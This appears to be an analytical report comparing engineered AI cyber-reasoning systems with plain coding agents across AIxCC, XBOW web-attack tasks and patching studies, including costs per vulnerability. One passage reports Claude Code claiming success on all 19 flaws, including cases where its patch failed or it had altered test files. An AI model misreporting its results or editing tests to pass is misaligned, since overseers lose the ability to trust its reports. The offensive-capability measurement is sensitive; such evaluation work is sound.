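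Buttercup and RoboDuck may have failed because of a single program, Wireshark. Its 47 fuzz targets each took up about 21 gigabytes once compiled, or roughly a terabyte in total. Zhang and colleagues think this filled the disks of systems that didn't delete files they no longer needed. RoboDuck's logs give this some support, because they show it was still working on first-phase challenges during the third phase. But the teams chose which records to send to the organisers, so the cause remains a hypothesis. Lacrosse stopped working early and produced little except more than 1,200 PoVs for the same flaw.

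RoboDuck also lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions. Only about 32% of its patches were correct, and most of the incorrect ones came in bursts on one or two challenges. Without the penalty, it would have beaten Buttercup, which finished 8.7 points ahead and won $3 million to RoboDuck's $1.5 million. Before the results came out, Trail of Bits had suggested that the teams' willingness to take risks could decide the ranking.

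Teams also lost points because of smaller faults. One flaw in systemd, which manages services on Linux, caused a crash only the second time the program ran on the same input. Systems that tested each PoV only once discarded correct answers, while the organisers ran each one 100 times. Several teams had included the sanitizer needed to detect an overflow in a video decoder, but only Buttercup handled it correctly. Atlantis had a 30-minute limit for patching each flaw, and in one Wireshark challenge the build used up most of that time. One of its patching agents later fixed the same flaw in the lab.

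Team Atlanta says the format demanded "extreme engineering reliability", and its own system, Atlantis, stood out for this. Atlantis scored in all seven phases and gained most of its lead in the last five, when several rivals had stopped or slowed down. A high score is therefore some evidence that a system's methods work, but a low score could be due to weak methods, a full disk or a wrong guess about the rules.

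These failures matter more for picking a winner than for judging how dangerous a model is. Unlike the competing teams, a criminal group running the same software could restart a crashed machine or buy a larger disk. The lower scores therefore probably understate what those systems could do with a person maintaining them.

### How many flaws a fuzzer finds without a model

Because the scores didn't show what each system could do, Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the planted flaws were to find. They ran a fuzzing component from Atlantis, without a language model, on every fuzz target known to lead to a planted flaw. Each run used 16 processor cores for up to six hours and stopped early if the fuzzer found all the planted flaws for that target. They repeated this three times and counted a flaw as found if any run triggered it.

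The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws. The three runs used 8,906 core-hours in total, about half of what Team Atlanta had planned to use on a single challenge. Six finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzer had missed, and together they found 22 different ones. Subtraction gives the remaining rows of the table.

| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
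| Found by fuzzing alone | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by finalists | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

If DARPA's 54 flaws include these 22, the fuzzer could have found the other 32, about 59% of the total, without a model. A model may still have helped the finalists find some of those 32 sooner.

The fuzzer's task was easier than the finalists'. Zhang and colleagues ran it only on fuzz targets they knew led to a flaw, while the finalists had to search 301 targets and write patches at the same time. But the fuzzer might have found more with extra time, different software or the collections of starting files that some teams had prepared, so the figure of 34 is an estimate for one reasonable configuration.

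The organisers' choices also raised the fuzzer's share. They made most of the flaws in Wireshark, systemd and the network proxy shadowsocks easy to trigger, because they wanted to use those programs to test patching and sorting duplicates. These three programs contained 21 of the 40 flaws in C. With a different selection of flaws, the fuzzer could easily have found much less than 75% of those in C.

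In Java, the fuzzer found only 17%. Java programs often expect highly structured input, such as XML documents, which random changes tend to break. Many of the planted flaws made the program hang or run out of memory, and fuzzers handle both badly. The starting files that came with the Java projects were also worse. An engineered system therefore had far more room to improve on the fuzzer's results in Java than in C.

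### What the finalists added

Of the 22 flaws that only the finalists found, 15 were in challenges about a recent code change. The changes that contained planted flaws were 163 to 1,407 lines long, short enough for a model to read in full. The model could then look for the mistake and write an input to trigger it, while an ordinary fuzzer treats the change like the rest of the program.

Other flaws could be triggered only by inputs that a fuzzer would almost never produce by chance. One required a PDF containing a particular kind of form, and another required a valid spreadsheet. Some programs checked the input against a text pattern, decompressed it or decoded a web address before reaching the faulty line. Models could read these requirements in the source code and write a script to generate inputs that met them.

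Zhang and colleagues credit most of the gain to language models, for two reasons. Nearly all the teams had added models to their fuzzing, while few had made other major improvements. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain used mostly basic fuzzing plus models, and all three found several flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. Atlantis and BugBuster also had directed fuzzing, which steers a fuzzer towards chosen lines of code, but it did not help them find any flaws in code changes that the systems without it had missed.

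Kim and colleagues' logs from Atlantis also support this. Atlantis-Multilang, the part that relied more on models, produced 84 of the 118 PoVs that passed the competition's automatic checks. But it also used fuzzers, the logs were incomplete, and some of the 118 later turned out to be duplicates.

BugBuster is harder to fit into this explanation. Its team spent only about $1,100 on model calls, against $29,400 for Atlantis. Yet six of the seven finalists found at least seven flaws beyond the fuzzer's reach, and BugBuster must be one of them, since Lacrosse had only one correct PoV. A few good starting files from a model may be enough, but BugBuster also had a customised fuzzer and a large collection of inputs that had crashed other programs, and either could explain part of the gain. Nobody can separate these causes without a run with the models switched off.

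The fuzzer and the finalists all missed seven flaws. Two were in curl and required inputs that had passed through several steps of scrambling or encryption, and the models' errors added up across those steps. The other five were in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files. One easily triggered hang kept stopping the fuzzer before it could reach the flaws behind it, and the hangs looked so alike that the systems tended to treat them as the same bug. No team tried the obvious workaround of temporarily patching the first hang so that the search could continue.

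### Claude Code and a minimal agent on the patches

The only plain agent in Zhang and colleagues' study was Claude Code, which they used for patching. They compared it with MultiRetrieval, a minimal patching agent from Atlantis that searches the code, writes a fix and tries again if the fix fails. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data ended before the organisers created the challenges. Each agent received a working PoV, the sanitizer's report and the list of functions active at the crash, and could produce up to three patches in each of three runs.

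Claude Code correctly patched 33 of the 63 flaws and MultiRetrieval 31. Together the two agents patched 36 different flaws. The seven finalists together patched 43, including 16 that neither agent fixed, but failed on nine that at least one agent fixed.

Atlantis, the best single system, submitted 31 correct patches, some of which may have been for zero-days. So a general coding assistant with an older model fixed about as many flaws as the competition's winner, but the conditions were very unequal. Claude Code started with the PoV, had up to nine tries and didn't have to divide its time among dozens of challenges. Atlantis had to find flaws itself before it could patch them. However, the finalists could use newer models, such as o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.

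Automatic checks overstated how many flaws the agents had fixed. For 53 flaws (84%), Claude Code produced patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. Two experts then rejected its patches for 20 of those flaws, which lowered its success rate to 52%. They also rejected MultiRetrieval's patches for 26 of 57 flaws. Some of the rejected patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without correcting the error that caused it. Another, in an image library, prevented the crash but gave pixels at the edges the wrong colour.

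Among the finalists' scored patches, 16% of Atlantis's, 21% of Buttercup's and 38% of Claude Code's were wrong. The more accurate systems tested their patches on several proofs of vulnerability, fuzzed the patched program or had a model criticise the fix. These checks probably helped, and a team could add them to a plain agent fairly easily. But the systems also used different models and attempted different flaws, so the comparison doesn't show how much the checks helped.

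Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system with no new methods, only parallel fuzzing and a simple patching agent, would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

### How much headroom the final could contain

A flaw is evidence of headroom only if an engineered system found it and neither a fuzzer nor a plain agent with the same model could have. The fuzzing experiment shows that at most 22 of 63 flaws (35%) could meet this test for the seven finalists together, and at most 16 (25%) for any single finalist. The true number is lower if a plain agent could also have found some of these flaws, and it could be zero.

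This ceiling applies only to what the systems did in the final. If Buttercup hadn't stopped after the third phase, it might have found more flaws that the fuzzer couldn't reach. With a longer run, the fuzzer might have found some of the 22 itself. The tasks ended at a crash, so the final provides no estimate of headroom for writing exploits or breaking into networks.

Zhang and colleagues never asked Claude Code to find a bug, and no finalist competed against a plain agent on that task. A plain agent might well have done fairly well, because 15 of the 22 flaws were in changes short enough to read in one go, and it could have written its own input scripts and checked the results with a sanitizer. But models from early 2025 may have needed the debuggers and other aids that several finalists gave their agents.

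Ablations, runs with one component removed, would show how much the models contributed. The researchers thought the best way would be to move all the techniques onto one platform and give them the same resources, but considered that too expensive. They were also not fully independent. Some had built finalist systems, others worked for the competition's organiser, Kudu Dynamics, and a gift from Team Atlanta helped to pay for the research. They shared their description of the systems with all seven teams, but only three confirmed it.

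The authors don't obviously stand to gain from the result, though. Members of the winning team helped to show that an ordinary fuzzer could find more than half of the planted flaws and that Claude Code could patch about as many as Atlantis did. Their evidence for crediting language models with the other 22 flaws is weak, because they inferred it from which components the teams had built and didn't test what those components did.

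## Controlled comparisons: engineered systems against plain agents with the same model

The AI Cyber Challenge didn't show how well a plain agent would have found the same bugs. Researchers have come closer to comparing engineered systems with plain agents on website attacks, because several teams have run their systems on the same public set of 104 tasks.

A fair comparison of two systems requires both to use the same model. *AWE* (2026) describes an engineered system, also called AWE, whose agents specialise in particular types of web flaw. It solved 51.9% of the tasks, while another system, MAPTA, solved 76.9%. The paper attributes the gap to MAPTA's freedom to run any code it writes. But AWE used Claude Sonnet 4 and MAPTA used GPT-5, a stronger model, so the 25-point gap could come from the designs, the models or both.

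Changing the model alone can produce a gap that large. When Dhakal and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 in the same plain agent, its average score rose from 67.3% to 92.3%, also 25 points. Anyone who compares a new system running a new model with an old system running an old one will credit the system's design with gains that came from the model.

The architecture residual is meant to remove this error by subtracting the score of a plain agent that uses the same model or the closest available one. Dhakal and colleagues calculate it from the plain agent's average score on one attempt. They treat a residual of up to 5 points as little practical difference, 5 to 15 points as a sign that the design may help, and more than 15 as a substantial advantage. These cut-offs are their own judgement, but they give a rough sense of scale.

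### Plain agents on XBOW's 104 tasks

XBOW's public web CTFs cover 26 categories of flaw, and most take only one to three steps to solve. Dhakal and colleagues put a new random flag in every application, so a model couldn't succeed by remembering an old one. They gave each agent a Linux machine with standard security tools and the application's web address.

Three general coding assistants, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, ran GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting with a limit of $0.75 per task. Codex also ran with two sets of security instructions, one in the task prompt and one in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions a model receives before any task.

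| Plain agent with GPT-5 | Tasks solved, first run | Second run | Solved in at least one run | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | $12.00 |
| Codex, detailed task prompt | 64 | 58 | 68 | $32.81 |
| Codex, security system prompt | 60 | 68 | 75 | $32.28 |

The choice of plain agent made a big difference. Codex averaged 67.3% and Pi 50%, so the same engineered system's residual would be about 17 points larger with Pi as the baseline than with Codex. Codex cost more than twice as much because it explored for longer, while the other two stopped earlier on many tasks they failed. Codex may also suit GPT-5 better, since OpenAI makes both.

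Both sets of security instructions lowered the average score and raised the cost. The two runs with the security system prompt differed by eight tasks, so chance may explain some of that prompt's lower average, but there is no sign that GPT-5 had unused skills that a better description of the job would have brought out. If engineered systems do get more out of a model on these tasks, they must do it through something other than security instructions.

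### MAPTA's lead came from a single agent

*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) describes MAPTA, a system with three roles. A coordinator plans the attack, other agents carry out parts of it, and a validation agent runs each exploit to check that it works. With GPT-5, MAPTA solved 80 of the 104 tasks, ten more than Codex's average, which gives a residual of 9.6 percentage points. Dhakal and colleagues credit the design for this difference and suggest that better planning raised the score.

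But David and Gervais ran the XBOW tasks with most of the design switched off. The coordinator worked alone, running shell commands and Python scripts, because they considered one agent enough for fairly simple applications. The flag replaced the validation agent. The 9.6-point difference is therefore between two single agents, each with a shell, and is not evidence that several cooperating agents using GPT-5 do better than one.

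Several other differences could explain MAPTA's lead. David and Gervais ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort rather than medium. They also gave it a description of each task, some of which contained hints about the flaw, while Dhakal and colleagues mention giving their agents only a web address. MAPTA's run cost $21.38 and Codex's cost $27.71, so higher spending doesn't explain the lead.

The reasoning setting alone might account for much of the difference. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems on the same benchmark, using GPT-5.2 with and without extended reasoning. Turning it on raised every system's score by 7 to 9 points. Going from medium to high effort is a smaller change than turning reasoning on, so the effect on MAPTA was probably smaller, but nobody has measured it.

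Luck is less likely to explain the whole lead. Codex solved 22 tasks in one of its two runs but not the other. If the tasks are independent, a single run's score has a standard deviation of about √(22/2), or 3.3 tasks. If MAPTA's score varies as much, the difference between one MAPTA run and the average of two Codex runs has a standard deviation of about 4.1 tasks. The lead of ten tasks is about two and a half times that.

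The results also varied by type of vulnerability. MAPTA solved 11 of the 13 tasks on server-side template injection, in which an attacker gets a website to run text that the attacker typed in, while Codex averaged 6.5. On the 23 cross-site scripting tasks, MAPTA solved 13 and Codex averaged 16.5. Hints in some task descriptions would explain this pattern at least as well as better planning would.

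Two Codex runs together solved 81 of the 104 tasks (77.9%), one more than MAPTA. They cost about $55, more than twice as much as MAPTA's run, so the comparison isn't on equal terms. But an extra $34 across 104 targets would matter little to an attacker determined to get in.

### PentestGPT V2 and the weak baseline

PentestGPT V2 is a better test of engineering, because Deng and colleagues ran it with all its components enabled. They designed it after reading the logs of 200 failed attempts by five older systems. In 42% of the failures, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool, used one wrongly or misread its output. In the other 58%, the agent had what it needed but searched badly. Some agents forgot passwords they had already found, and others spent the whole run on a dead end.

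To fix the tool problems, Deng and colleagues wrote interfaces for 38 security programs, which check the model's commands and tidy up the output, and added a searchable library of documentation. To improve the search, the system keeps a tree of possible attacks and estimates the difficulty of each branch:

D = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S).

H is the model's estimate of how many steps remain, scaled from 0 to 1 across the open branches. E is the strength of the evidence, C is the share of the model's context window already used, and S is the success rate so far on that branch. The system gathers more information if D is above 0.6 and attacks if D is below 0.3. In between, the model decides. The system drops a branch when D stays above 0.8 after three attempts.

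Suppose the agent suspects a flaw in a login page, with H = 0.4, E = 0.5, C = 0.2 and S = 0.5. D is then 0.41, and the model decides what to do. If the agent finds a working password, E rises to 1 and D falls to 0.26, so the system attacks. A separate database stores the password so that the agent can't lose it when the conversation gets long.

This can stop an agent from repeating an attack that isn't working. On one practice machine, the original PentestGPT made 47 failed attempts to crack a stored password. PentestGPT V2's difficulty estimate rose as its own attempts failed, and it found another way past the login. On another machine, the same rule made V2 drop the only attack that would have worked. The target used an undocumented protocol and the first three attempts had failed, and the formula doesn't distinguish unfamiliar attacks from impossible ones.

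With GPT-5.2 and extended reasoning, PentestGPT V2 solved 85% of the XBOW tasks in the best of three runs and 83% on average, according to the text of Deng and colleagues' paper. The caption of their results table contradicts this by calling all the figures averages. Dhakal and colleagues got an average of 79.8% from Codex with GPT-5.2. That is 5.2 points below PentestGPT V2's best run but only about 3 points below its average, a smaller gap than the 5 points Dhakal and colleagues count as a meaningful difference. Two Codex runs together solved 88.5% of the tasks.

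Deng and colleagues' own experiment gives a much larger figure. They started with GPT-5.2 in a bare shell and added the parts of the system one at a time.

| Set-up with GPT-5.2 | XBOW tasks solved | Practice machines taken over, of 13 | Hosts taken over in a company network, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare shell | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tool interfaces | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty estimates and attack tree | 77% | 11 | 3 |
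| With stored facts (full system) | 85% | 12 | 4 |
| Codex | 79.8% | Not tested | Not tested |

On the XBOW tasks, the full system scored 31 points higher than the bare shell. Codex, which has none of the system's components, scored almost 26 points higher than the bare shell with the same model. A good general coding assistant therefore appears to achieve most of the gain that the security engineering produced. Part of the 26 points may come from differences in budget, prompts or repairs to the tasks, because the two teams ran their tests separately.

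How much capability an official assessment misses depends as much on the quality of the tester's scaffold as on the engineered system. On tasks of this kind, an assessment could miss 30 points if the tester uses something like the bare shell, but it might miss 3 to 5 if the tester uses something as good as Codex.

Engineering can also make a model do worse. In tests by Deng and colleagues, four older systems using GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning solved 50% to 61% of the tasks, at least 18 percentage points below Codex. With GPT-5, five older systems solved 40% to 49%, less than any of the three plain agents averaged. Broken tasks can't explain these low scores, because PentestGPT V2 solved up to 91% in the same study with Claude Opus 4.5.

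Deng and colleagues think the older designs compensate for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. For example, the original PentestGPT summarised its notes because models could read only a little text at a time. As evidence, they report that the relative spread between systems fell by half when they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. But in percentage points, the gap between the best and worst system fell only from 12 to 9. Codex's lead over all of these systems is stronger evidence that much of the older engineering no longer helps.

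The longer tasks could turn out differently. Taking over hosts in the simulated company network takes five to ten connected steps, and better tools alone didn't help there. Adding planning and stored facts raised the number of hosts taken over from two to four. But the comparison is again with the bare shell, which also did badly on the web tasks. No one has run Codex or a similar plain agent on the network, so we don't know how much of the improvement it would have matched.

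Dhakal and colleagues didn't rerun either engineered system, so even their matched comparisons combine results from different laboratories. Some of the benchmark's 104 applications had also stopped working, and each team had to make its own repairs. David and Gervais repaired 43 applications, and Dhakal and colleagues about 40. Small differences between the repaired versions could easily shift a remaining difference of 3 to 5 points.

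### When the plain agent gets a newer model

With GPT-5.5, Codex solved 96 tasks in each of two runs and 99 different tasks across the two. Its 92.3% average is slightly higher than PentestGPT V2's best result, 91% with Claude Opus 4.5. Because the models differ, this isn't a fair test of PentestGPT V2's design, but it does show that a plain agent with a later model can catch up with an engineered system within months.

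GPT-5.5's higher spending limit, $5 per task against $0.75 for GPT-5, wasn't the main reason for its success. It solved 89 tasks for no more than $0.75 each, more than GPT-5 solved in two runs combined. Over two runs, it also used about a third as many tokens as GPT-5.2.

Prior exposure is harder to rule out, because the tasks have been public since 2024 and a newer model may have seen the applications or discussions of them in training. Random flags stop a model from repeating a memorised answer, but it could still recognise the flaw. David and Gervais found no published solutions in 2025, so prior exposure probably affected the GPT-5 scores less than the GPT-5.5 scores.

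A score of 92.3% also leaves little room on the benchmark to show the value of engineering. Even a perfect system would score only 7.7 points higher, about half the difference that Dhakal and colleagues consider substantial.

Engineering may have mattered more for older models. According to David and Gervais, XBOW reported in July 2024 that its system solved 84.6% of the tasks. The five research systems that Deng and colleagues ran with GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved 27% to 39%. If XBOW's figure is right, good engineering more than doubled the score. But XBOW created the benchmark and has not published enough detail for anyone else to check the result.

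### Four ways to build a patching agent

A better-controlled test used flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, though it tested software repair rather than attack. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, compared four designs on 19 flaws in Java programs. They ran every design themselves and gave each one the source code, the recent change that introduced the flaw, a PoV and the project's tests.

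The first design was FuzzingBrain's fixed workflow, in which conventional tools picked out the relevant functions, a model rewrote them, and the system tested the result and sent any errors back to the model. The second was a single agent that chose its own steps but could use only special tools for searching, editing and testing code. The third divided the job among six agents, including one that looked for the root cause and one that studied failed patches. The fourth was Claude Code, which could write and run its own scripts.

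| Design | Flaws repaired with GPT-5, of 19 | With Claude Sonnet 4.5, of 19 | Median tokens per repair with Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 12 | 10 | 37,000 |
| Single agent with special tools | 12 | 13 | 95,000 |
| Six agents | 13 | 8 | 111,000 |
| Claude Code | Not run | 16 | 179,000 |

With Sonnet 4.5, the best purpose-built design repaired three fewer flaws than Claude Code, an architecture residual of about −16 points. So few flaws were tested that chance could easily explain this difference. The gap is clearer for the six-agent design, which repaired only half as many flaws as Claude Code with the same model. Its extra agents repeated search and analysis many times on hard flaws, which raised the cost without always producing a patch.

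The medians come from the token counts that Xu and colleagues list for successful repairs, so each row covers a slightly different set of flaws. Claude Code usually used the most tokens, but its use was more predictable and never exceeded about 370,000 per repair. The single agent with special tools used over two million on one repair. Claude Code was also quick, taking 3 to 12 minutes per repair. One repair with the fixed workflow took 81 minutes, partly because rebuilding and testing a large program can take longer than the model's work.

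Three of the four researchers had worked on FuzzingBrain, so they had little reason to favour Claude Code. But they wrote the two agent-based designs for this study instead of using the finalists' finished systems, which may have been better. They also counted a patch as correct if it stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, although many wrong patches had passed such checks in Zhang and colleagues' study.

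Claude Code also reported success on all 19 flaws, including three where its patch failed the tests or where it had changed the test files. In one of these, it stopped after its first fix without checking that the fix worked on every PoV. The six-agent design with GPT-5 repaired the same flaw. An outside program that prevents the agent from finishing until every test passes might have helped, and it would need far less engineering than a team of agents.

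### Ten plain agents on 63 flaws

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) covers all 63 planted flaws from the final and adds the expert review that Xu and colleagues left out. The team tested ten combinations of four coding assistants (Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot) and five models. Each combination started with the source code, a crashing input and the crash log, and had up to three attempts to patch each flaw. Team members then manually reviewed all 630 results.

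The best configurations correctly repaired about 45 flaws (71%), slightly more than all seven finalists together had patched in the competition. The weakest repaired about 36 (57%), slightly more than Claude Code had managed with an older model. The plain agents again had the easier task, because they were given flaws that had already been found. Even so, the system that Team Atlanta built over two years no longer has an obvious advantage at patching.

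The model mattered more than the assistant around it. Claude Opus 4.6 did clearly better than Opus 4.5, whereas changing the assistant usually made a difference of only a few patches. Copilot, which could run models from several companies, often did slightly better than the assistant made by the model's own developer. Team Atlanta ran each configuration only once, so the small differences may be due to chance.

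Between 20% and 40% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. The most common fault was changing how the program normally behaves, which occurred in 55 of the 145 wrong patches. Another 38 hid the crash without fixing its cause, for example by enlarging a buffer when the error was a miscalculated length.

The team then tested one piece of engineering that could reduce such errors. Several agents each wrote a patch, and another agent picked the one that looked most likely to be correct. The chosen patches were at least as good overall as the best single agent's, and three candidates worked about as well as ten. The gain was modest and required running three patching agents and a selector instead of one agent. The team doesn't report the cost in dollars.

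Some evidence favours engineered systems. *Prism* (2026) describes a system with separate teams of agents for analysing code, writing patches and evaluating them. It fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, 27 to 70 points more than the methods it was compared with. It also fixed 13 of 21 flaws where the crash report didn't include the location that needed fixing, which is where a careful search of the code should help most. A 27-point lead over a strong coding assistant with the same model would be evidence of considerable headroom, but a lead over something like Deng and colleagues' bare shell would mean much less.

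Patching performance is only indirect evidence of the ability to attack. A patching agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw, which an attacker would have to find and build, and it never has to turn the crash into a working exploit. Extra reviewers may also help a lot with patching because a wrong patch can pass every test, whereas an attacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in worked. The two jobs share some skills, such as reading unfamiliar code and tracing an error to its source, and the plain agents did well on these.

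### Finding flaws in large codebases

The web tasks are small, and the patching tasks come with the flaw already found. Engineering might help more when searching a large program for an unknown flaw, because no model can read millions of lines at once and something has to choose which parts it reads. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) gives agents real codebases, a $10 budget and 90 minutes to find a flaw and fix it. The agents had much more trouble finding the flaw than writing the patch, so good results on patching tasks may not carry over to tasks where the agent must also find the flaw.

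Switching between simple scaffolds seems to matter little for such work. *SecProbe* (2026) tested models on 353 tasks that required finding and repairing vulnerabilities, using two general-purpose scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and Terminus-2. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 passed 26.9% of its runs in one and 28.3% in the other, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 25.2% and 26.1%. By comparison, the strongest and weakest combinations of model and scaffold were almost 20 points apart. But neither scaffold has any security-specific components, so these results don't show what a full CRS would add.

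*Code-Augur* (2026) shows more clearly what each part of an engineered system contributes, because its evaluation credits every confirmed flaw to the part that directly exposed it. In this system, a model reads the code and writes down conditions that should always hold, for example that a length never exceeds the size of a buffer. A fuzzer then tries to break these conditions, and the model investigates each violation. Plain code review by the model found many flaws, broken conditions led to many more, and ordinary fuzzing found only a few shallow ones.

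A plain agent can also review code, so it might well have found the flaws in the first group. The flaws exposed by broken conditions are better candidates for headroom, because finding them took both the model and the fuzzer. Still, crediting each flaw to one part of the system doesn't show that a plain agent would have missed it. The agent might have found some of them with more reading, or by writing similar conditions itself.

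Other researchers argue that the system matters more than the model. According to *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026), Fort showed that small and openly available models often recognise bugs that Anthropic had announced with Claude Mythos when given only the function containing the bug. Another group found that models did better on single functions than on whole files, and that an open model matched a frontier one on single functions. But someone had already chosen the right function, and in a program with thousands of functions, choosing it is a large part of the work. A model that recognises a bug it has been pointed to may also raise false alarms about many harmless functions.

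These results make it plausible that a system that narrows the search well could get strong results from a fairly weak model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) suggests that the surrounding system may matter at least as much for cheap models as for the best ones, because a cheap model contributes less reasoning. But its experiment kept the model fixed, so it could not compare the effect of a better system with that of a better model. A direct test would run a CRS such as Atlantis and a plain agent such as Codex on the same unfamiliar code with equal budgets, first with a weak model and then with a strong one.

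## Inference budgets and the cost of each vulnerability

Two systems that run the same model can spend very different amounts on it. An engineered system may get more out of each model call than a plain agent does, or it may make more calls than the official test allowed.

### What the seven finalists spent

Each of the seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on models, or $945,000 in total. According to Carney's slides, the teams spent about $359,000, including about $82,000 on models. That was 38% of the total allowance but only 23% of the model allowance. More than three-quarters of the money they spent went on computing.

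Trail of Bits (2025) published each team's spending. The last two columns below give each system's total spending per flaw found and per correct patch, with zero-days included in both counts.

| System | Models | Computing | Total | Total per flaw found (calculated) | Total per correct patch (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | $29,400 | $73,900 | $103,300 | $2,400 | $3,330 |
| Buttercup | $21,100 | $18,500 | $39,600 | $1,410 | $2,080 |
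| RoboDuck | $11,500 | $20,300 | $31,800 | $940 | $1,590 |
| FuzzingBrain | $12,200 | $63,200 | $75,400 | $2,690 | $5,390 |
| Artiphishell | $2,900 | $54,900 | $57,800 | $2,060 | $5,250 |
| BugBuster | $1,100 | $38,700 | $39,800 | $970 | $13,270 |
| Lacrosse | $631 | $7,100 | $7,200 | $7,200 | $7,200 |

These totals add up to about $355,000, not $359,000, and nearly all of the difference is in model spending. Lacrosse's two parts also add up to slightly more than its total. Neither discrepancy is large enough to change the comparison.

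Zhang and colleagues found that no team used up either budget. Atlantis came closest, spending 87% of its computing budget and 59% of its model budget. Time, crashes and cautious settings seem to have limited the systems more than money did.

Zhang and colleagues also note that model spending follows the final ranking closely, with only FuzzingBrain and RoboDuck out of order. Spending more on model calls may have earned teams more points, but success probably also raised spending. Patches earned more points than any other kind of submission, and each new PoV gives the patching agents more work, so a system that finds more flaws spends more on model calls, while one that crashes stops spending.

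Spending has a much weaker relationship with the number of flaws found. Atlantis spent about 27 times as much on models as BugBuster and found two more flaws. FuzzingBrain spent more than twice as much in total as RoboDuck and found six fewer.

In the semifinal, systems had four hours and $100 of model calls for each challenge, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025). The final's model allowance averaged $943 per challenge, but Artiphishell spent an average of $55 per challenge and found 28 flaws, while BugBuster spent an average of $21 and found 41. Larger model budgets therefore can't explain much of these two systems' success in the final, although longer runs and more computing might.

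None of these figures include the cost of building the systems. Trail of Bits reports that each finalist received $2 million to improve its system in the year before the final, a total of $14 million, or about 39 times the cost of the scored round. According to DARPA, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also each donated $50,000 of model credits to every team to support development. Someone who downloads a finished system today pays none of this, but a team building a comparable one from scratch might have to.

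### Where the $152 figure might come from

DARPA announced "an average cost per competition task of about $152" and compared it with bug bounties, the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Kathleen Fisher of DARPA called the figure the cost "per successful task". The ACTION Institute, whose director advises the team behind Artiphishell, described it as the average cost of identifying and patching a vulnerability.

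Carney defined it more narrowly, as the cost of a "task success", which could be a PoV, a patch, a verdict on another tool's alert or a bundle that pairs such submissions. A system that finds a flaw, patches it and pairs the two has three successes. If each cost $152, the total for that flaw would be about $456.

It is also not obvious how the spending yields a cost of $152 per success. At that price, $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues' data contain only about 430 distinct correct submissions: 203 PoVs, 99 patches, 91 bundles and just under 40 verdicts on alerts. The table shows how much the cost depends on what one counts.

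| $359,000 divided by | Cost of each (calculated) |
|---|---|
| About 430 correct, non-duplicate submissions | $830 |
| 203 correct PoVs | $1,770 |
| 99 correct patches | $3,630 |
| 79 distinct flaws found, planted and real | $4,540 |
| 54 planted flaws found | $6,650 |
| 43 planted flaws patched | $8,350 |

Neither DARPA nor Carney published the calculation behind the $152, so any explanation is conjecture. DARPA may have counted duplicates. Lacrosse submitted more than 1,200 PoVs for one flaw, and counting them all would bring the total to about 1,630. To account for the $152, the other six systems would need to have submitted about 730 duplicates between them. This is plausible, since Atlantis found only 43 flaws but 118 of its PoVs passed the automatic checks.

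DARPA may instead have counted only model spending. Dividing $82,000 by $152 gives about 540 successes, which is much closer to 430, but this would leave out most of the spending. Dividing $82,000 by the 54 planted flaws gives about $1,520, ten times the published figure, so that figure may have a misplaced decimal point. The factor of ten could be a coincidence, though, and dividing by planted flaws doesn't fit Carney's definition. Reading "per competition task" literally doesn't give $152 either, because seven teams working on 53 challenges makes 371 tasks at about $970 each.

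The comparison with bug bounties is misleading whichever explanation is right. A company normally pays a bounty only for the first report of a flaw it didn't know about, so the closest equivalent in the final is a zero-day. Dividing all the spending by the 25 zero-days gives about $14,400 each, almost 95 times DARPA's figure. This overstates the cost of finding a zero-day, because the systems spent much of their effort on planted flaws and patches.

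The $6,650 per planted flaw should also be interpreted carefully, because it includes the cost of several systems finding the same flaw. Atlantis found its 43 flaws for about $2,400 each. The other six systems cost another $256,000 and added 36 distinct flaws, at about $7,100 each.

A fuzzer could have found many of the planted flaws far more cheaply. Atlantis's team planned to use about 950,000 core-hours, which works out to about 8 cents each if it kept to the plan. At that price, the fuzzing experiment by Zhang and colleagues cost about $700 and found 34 planted flaws without a model, at $21 each. But they already knew which fuzz targets led to flaws. Running all 301 targets three times for six hours would have cost about $7,000, or roughly $200 per flaw. Even if this rough estimate is several times too low, these 34 flaws account for little of the $359,000, so most of the money must have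 gone on harder flaws, patches and duplicated work.

### What one evaluation attempt costs

AISI and several other testers set their limits in tokens, which are hard to compare with the competition's dollar amounts. The logs from Dhakal and colleagues provide a rough conversion rate. GPT-5.5 used 102.9 million tokens in 208 attempts at the XBOW web tasks, at a total cost of about $139, or $1.35 per million tokens. At that rate, AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens would cost about $3.40, and the 50 million tokens that McFadyen and colleagues allowed would cost about $68.

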